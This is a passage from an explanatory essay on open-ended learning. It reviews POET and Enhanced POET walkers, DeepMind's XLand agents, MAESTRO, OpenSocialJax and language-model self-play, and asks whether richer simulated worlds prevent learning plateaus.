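3. It tries every walker on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

In one run, a walker learned to shuffle across level ground in a crouch. The system moved a copy to a course with small stumps, where crouching made it stumble, and it learned to stand up and jump. When the system returned this walker to the level course, it did better than the original and then developed a faster, more efficient walk. It eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for a croucher that had the same amount of training but never left the level course.

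Wang and colleagues tested whether walkers needed this sequence of courses by trying to train new walkers directly on courses from runs with only one type of obstacle. The new walkers typically stopped in front of an obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling. Their best scores on three of the courses were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while success required 230.

Three other runs, of up to 25,200 rounds, combined gaps, stumps and rough ground. The researchers compared these runs with a planned series of courses that got steadily harder until they matched one of POET's. With the same amount of computation, training on the planned series often worked for the easiest of three classes of difficult course, but not for the two harder ones. When the researchers ran POET three more times without exchanging walkers between courses, it solved no courses in the hardest class.

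The walkers' results show that four fixed actions can support a long series of new skills if the tasks keep changing. The walkers never met, so this wasn't an autocurriculum between opponents.

### A plateau that moved

The first version of POET could vary only a few features, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) instead used small neural networks to generate the ground. These networks could grow, so the ground could become more and more intricate.

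They also needed a way to recognise a new kind of course without listing its features, so they ranked all the walkers on each new course. A walker that keeps one leg raised may come last on level ground because it wastes energy, but first on a course with high stumps. If a new course changes the ranking a lot, it probably tests something different.

The measure of progress was the number of courses that the system had both created and solved. A course counted only if it was neither too hard nor too easy for every walker so far in the run. The original version's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. The enhanced version's count was still climbing when the runs ended at 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000.

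This is the closest to a direct test of whether a richer world postpones a plateau. The walker and its four actions stayed the same, but both the courses and the method of choosing them changed. Wang and colleagues attribute the original's plateau to its limited supply of obstacles, and another of their tests supports this. When they used the new ranking method with the old kind of course, it produced about the same variety as before and needed 82 per cent more computation. The richer courses are therefore the more likely reason for the improvement.

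However, the count measures new courses rather than new strategies, and a walker may cross several new courses in much the same way. Wang and colleagues also expect the enhanced version to level off eventually, because a two-legged walker can cross only a limited number of kinds of ground.

### XLand: changing the game, the world and the players

POET varied the terrain, but the agent's goal was always to walk to the end of it. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which the goals vary too. Each task combines a game, a terrain and other players. One goal might be to stand near a purple cube, and another to see the opponent without being seen.

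The training software generated tasks that were neither too hard nor too easy for the agent's current ability, and adjusted how it chose them as training went on. Each new generation of agents learned partly from the previous one. By the fifth generation, every agent had experienced 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games in 4,000 landscapes.

DeepMind then tested the agents on games they hadn't trained on, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents scored points on every computer-generated test task except a handful that were impossible even for a person. Some agents used objects to block an opponent's view or made ramps. Many moved things around until they happened to reach a rewarding arrangement, and DeepMind acknowledges that much of the behaviour looked accidental.

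*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents (2021)*, the technical report on the same work, calls the training open-ended because the system kept revising its own measure of progress. The results are better evidence of breadth than of invention, because agents had already made ramps and blocked views in hide-and-seek, and an agent can succeed at a new task with an old strategy. New abilities began to level off in AdA, XLand's successor, despite its 25 billion possible tasks.

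### Choosing tasks and opponents together

Changing the world and the opponents separately can miss the most useful combinations, because the world and the opponent that are each hardest on average don't necessarily make the hardest pair. For example, a maze may be easy against a careless opponent but very difficult against one that waits at the corners. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, a method that chooses both together. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a collection of worlds in which the learning agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve.

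A large number of tasks can still contain little variety. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, put teams of language-model agents in worlds whose hidden rules change between episodes. In one world, agents have to clean a river so that apples will grow. They combine tools in pairs, and seven of the 16 possible pairs have a cleaning effect. Assigning seven different effects to 16 pairs gives

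$$\frac{16!}{9!} = 57{,}657{,}600$$

sets of rules. But the seven effects are always the same, and only the pairs that produce them change. An agent that knows how to test pairs systematically can use the same strategy in all 57 million versions.

Each set of rules stayed in place for five trials, and the agents discovered nearly all the useful pairs they found during the first two. They may have had no reason to continue, since teammates could specialise in different tools. In a second world, with more than 60 million possible sets of rules, every team eventually used up the shared supply of apples. Guo and colleagues ran only three episodes per model in each world, but neither result suggests that a huge number of rule sets is enough to keep producing new strategies.

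### Language models that write the players

Self-play usually improves a policy through many small changes, so it can get stuck when every small change makes the policy worse. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) had a language model write policies as computer programs, so the model could replace one approach with a completely different one.

They tested this on a game of tag between two simulated cars. At each step, a car can only choose a direction. The pursuer is faster but can't turn sharply, and it has 1,000 steps to catch the other car. The language model, GPT-4o, received two competing programs and the result of their contest, then wrote a replacement for each side in turn.

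Dharna and colleagues compared four versions of the method. The first kept only the latest program for each side and tried to improve it. The second collected programs that differed from one another, however badly they played. The third combined these aims by adding a program to its collection if the language model judged it new, and otherwise making it compete with the most similar program for a place. In the fourth, the language model wrote one program after another without being given any results.

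The cars' programs included several methods for predicting an opponent's path, searches through possible future moves, and imaginary targets to hide beside. To measure variety and quality together, Dharna and colleagues arranged the programs on a map of 625 squares according to their code. They averaged the best score in each square, counting empty squares as zero. The combined method had the highest average.

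Statistical tests didn't show that its best individual programs were better than those from the other methods. Even the version without feedback wrote strong pursuers. Dharna and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4o's training data included textbooks and published code on this kind of problem. In a second, text-based game, the version without feedback did much worse, so self-play may help more when the model hasn't already learned the answers.

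The experiment demonstrates well that many policies can share one simple action. It is weaker evidence of invention, because most of the methods it reports were already well known. It also can't show whether new strategies would have kept coming, because each run stopped at 250 programs a side.

### Would a rich enough world remove the plateau?

Some researchers think the plateaus come from simple worlds and will disappear in richer ones. Wang and colleagues call their algorithm "arguably unbounded" and attribute the expected slowdown to the obstacle courses. DeepMind says only the range of possible environments and the agent's neural network limit XLand's training.

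*Towards open-ended dynamics in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, 2025) emphasises agents that change their own surroundings. Each change creates new pressures, the agents adapt to them, and their new behaviour changes the surroundings again. In one of Hamon's simulations, agents learned a kind of farming, helping useful resources to spread. Hamon thinks such feedback could continue indefinitely. The best evidence for this view is life on Earth, which has kept producing new forms for billions of years. Living things are a large part of one another's environment, so they keep creating new problems for one another as they evolve.

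The opposing view is that designers always set the limit through their choice of world and reward. POET's designers chose a two-legged walker and rewarded it for moving forward, so no obstacle course could lead it to trade or build a shelter. XLand has far more goals, but people still decided what kinds of goal the software could generate. Even a system that invents its own tasks needs someone to write the rule for deciding which ones are worth keeping.

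This is literally true, but the limit matters only if it arrives soon enough. The laws of physics limit evolution too, and nobody has seen it plateau as a result. In the systems studied so far, the limit has usually arrived early. The original POET stopped producing new challenges within a run of ordinary length, and AdA levelled off in about a month. But Enhanced POET kept producing new challenges for longer, so a plateau in one world is weak evidence of where agents with the same actions would stop in another.

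If Enhanced POET eventually levels off, researchers could restart it with either a richer kind of course or a walker with an extra joint. The extra joint would add an action without changing the courses, a comparison that the hide-and-seek work lacks.
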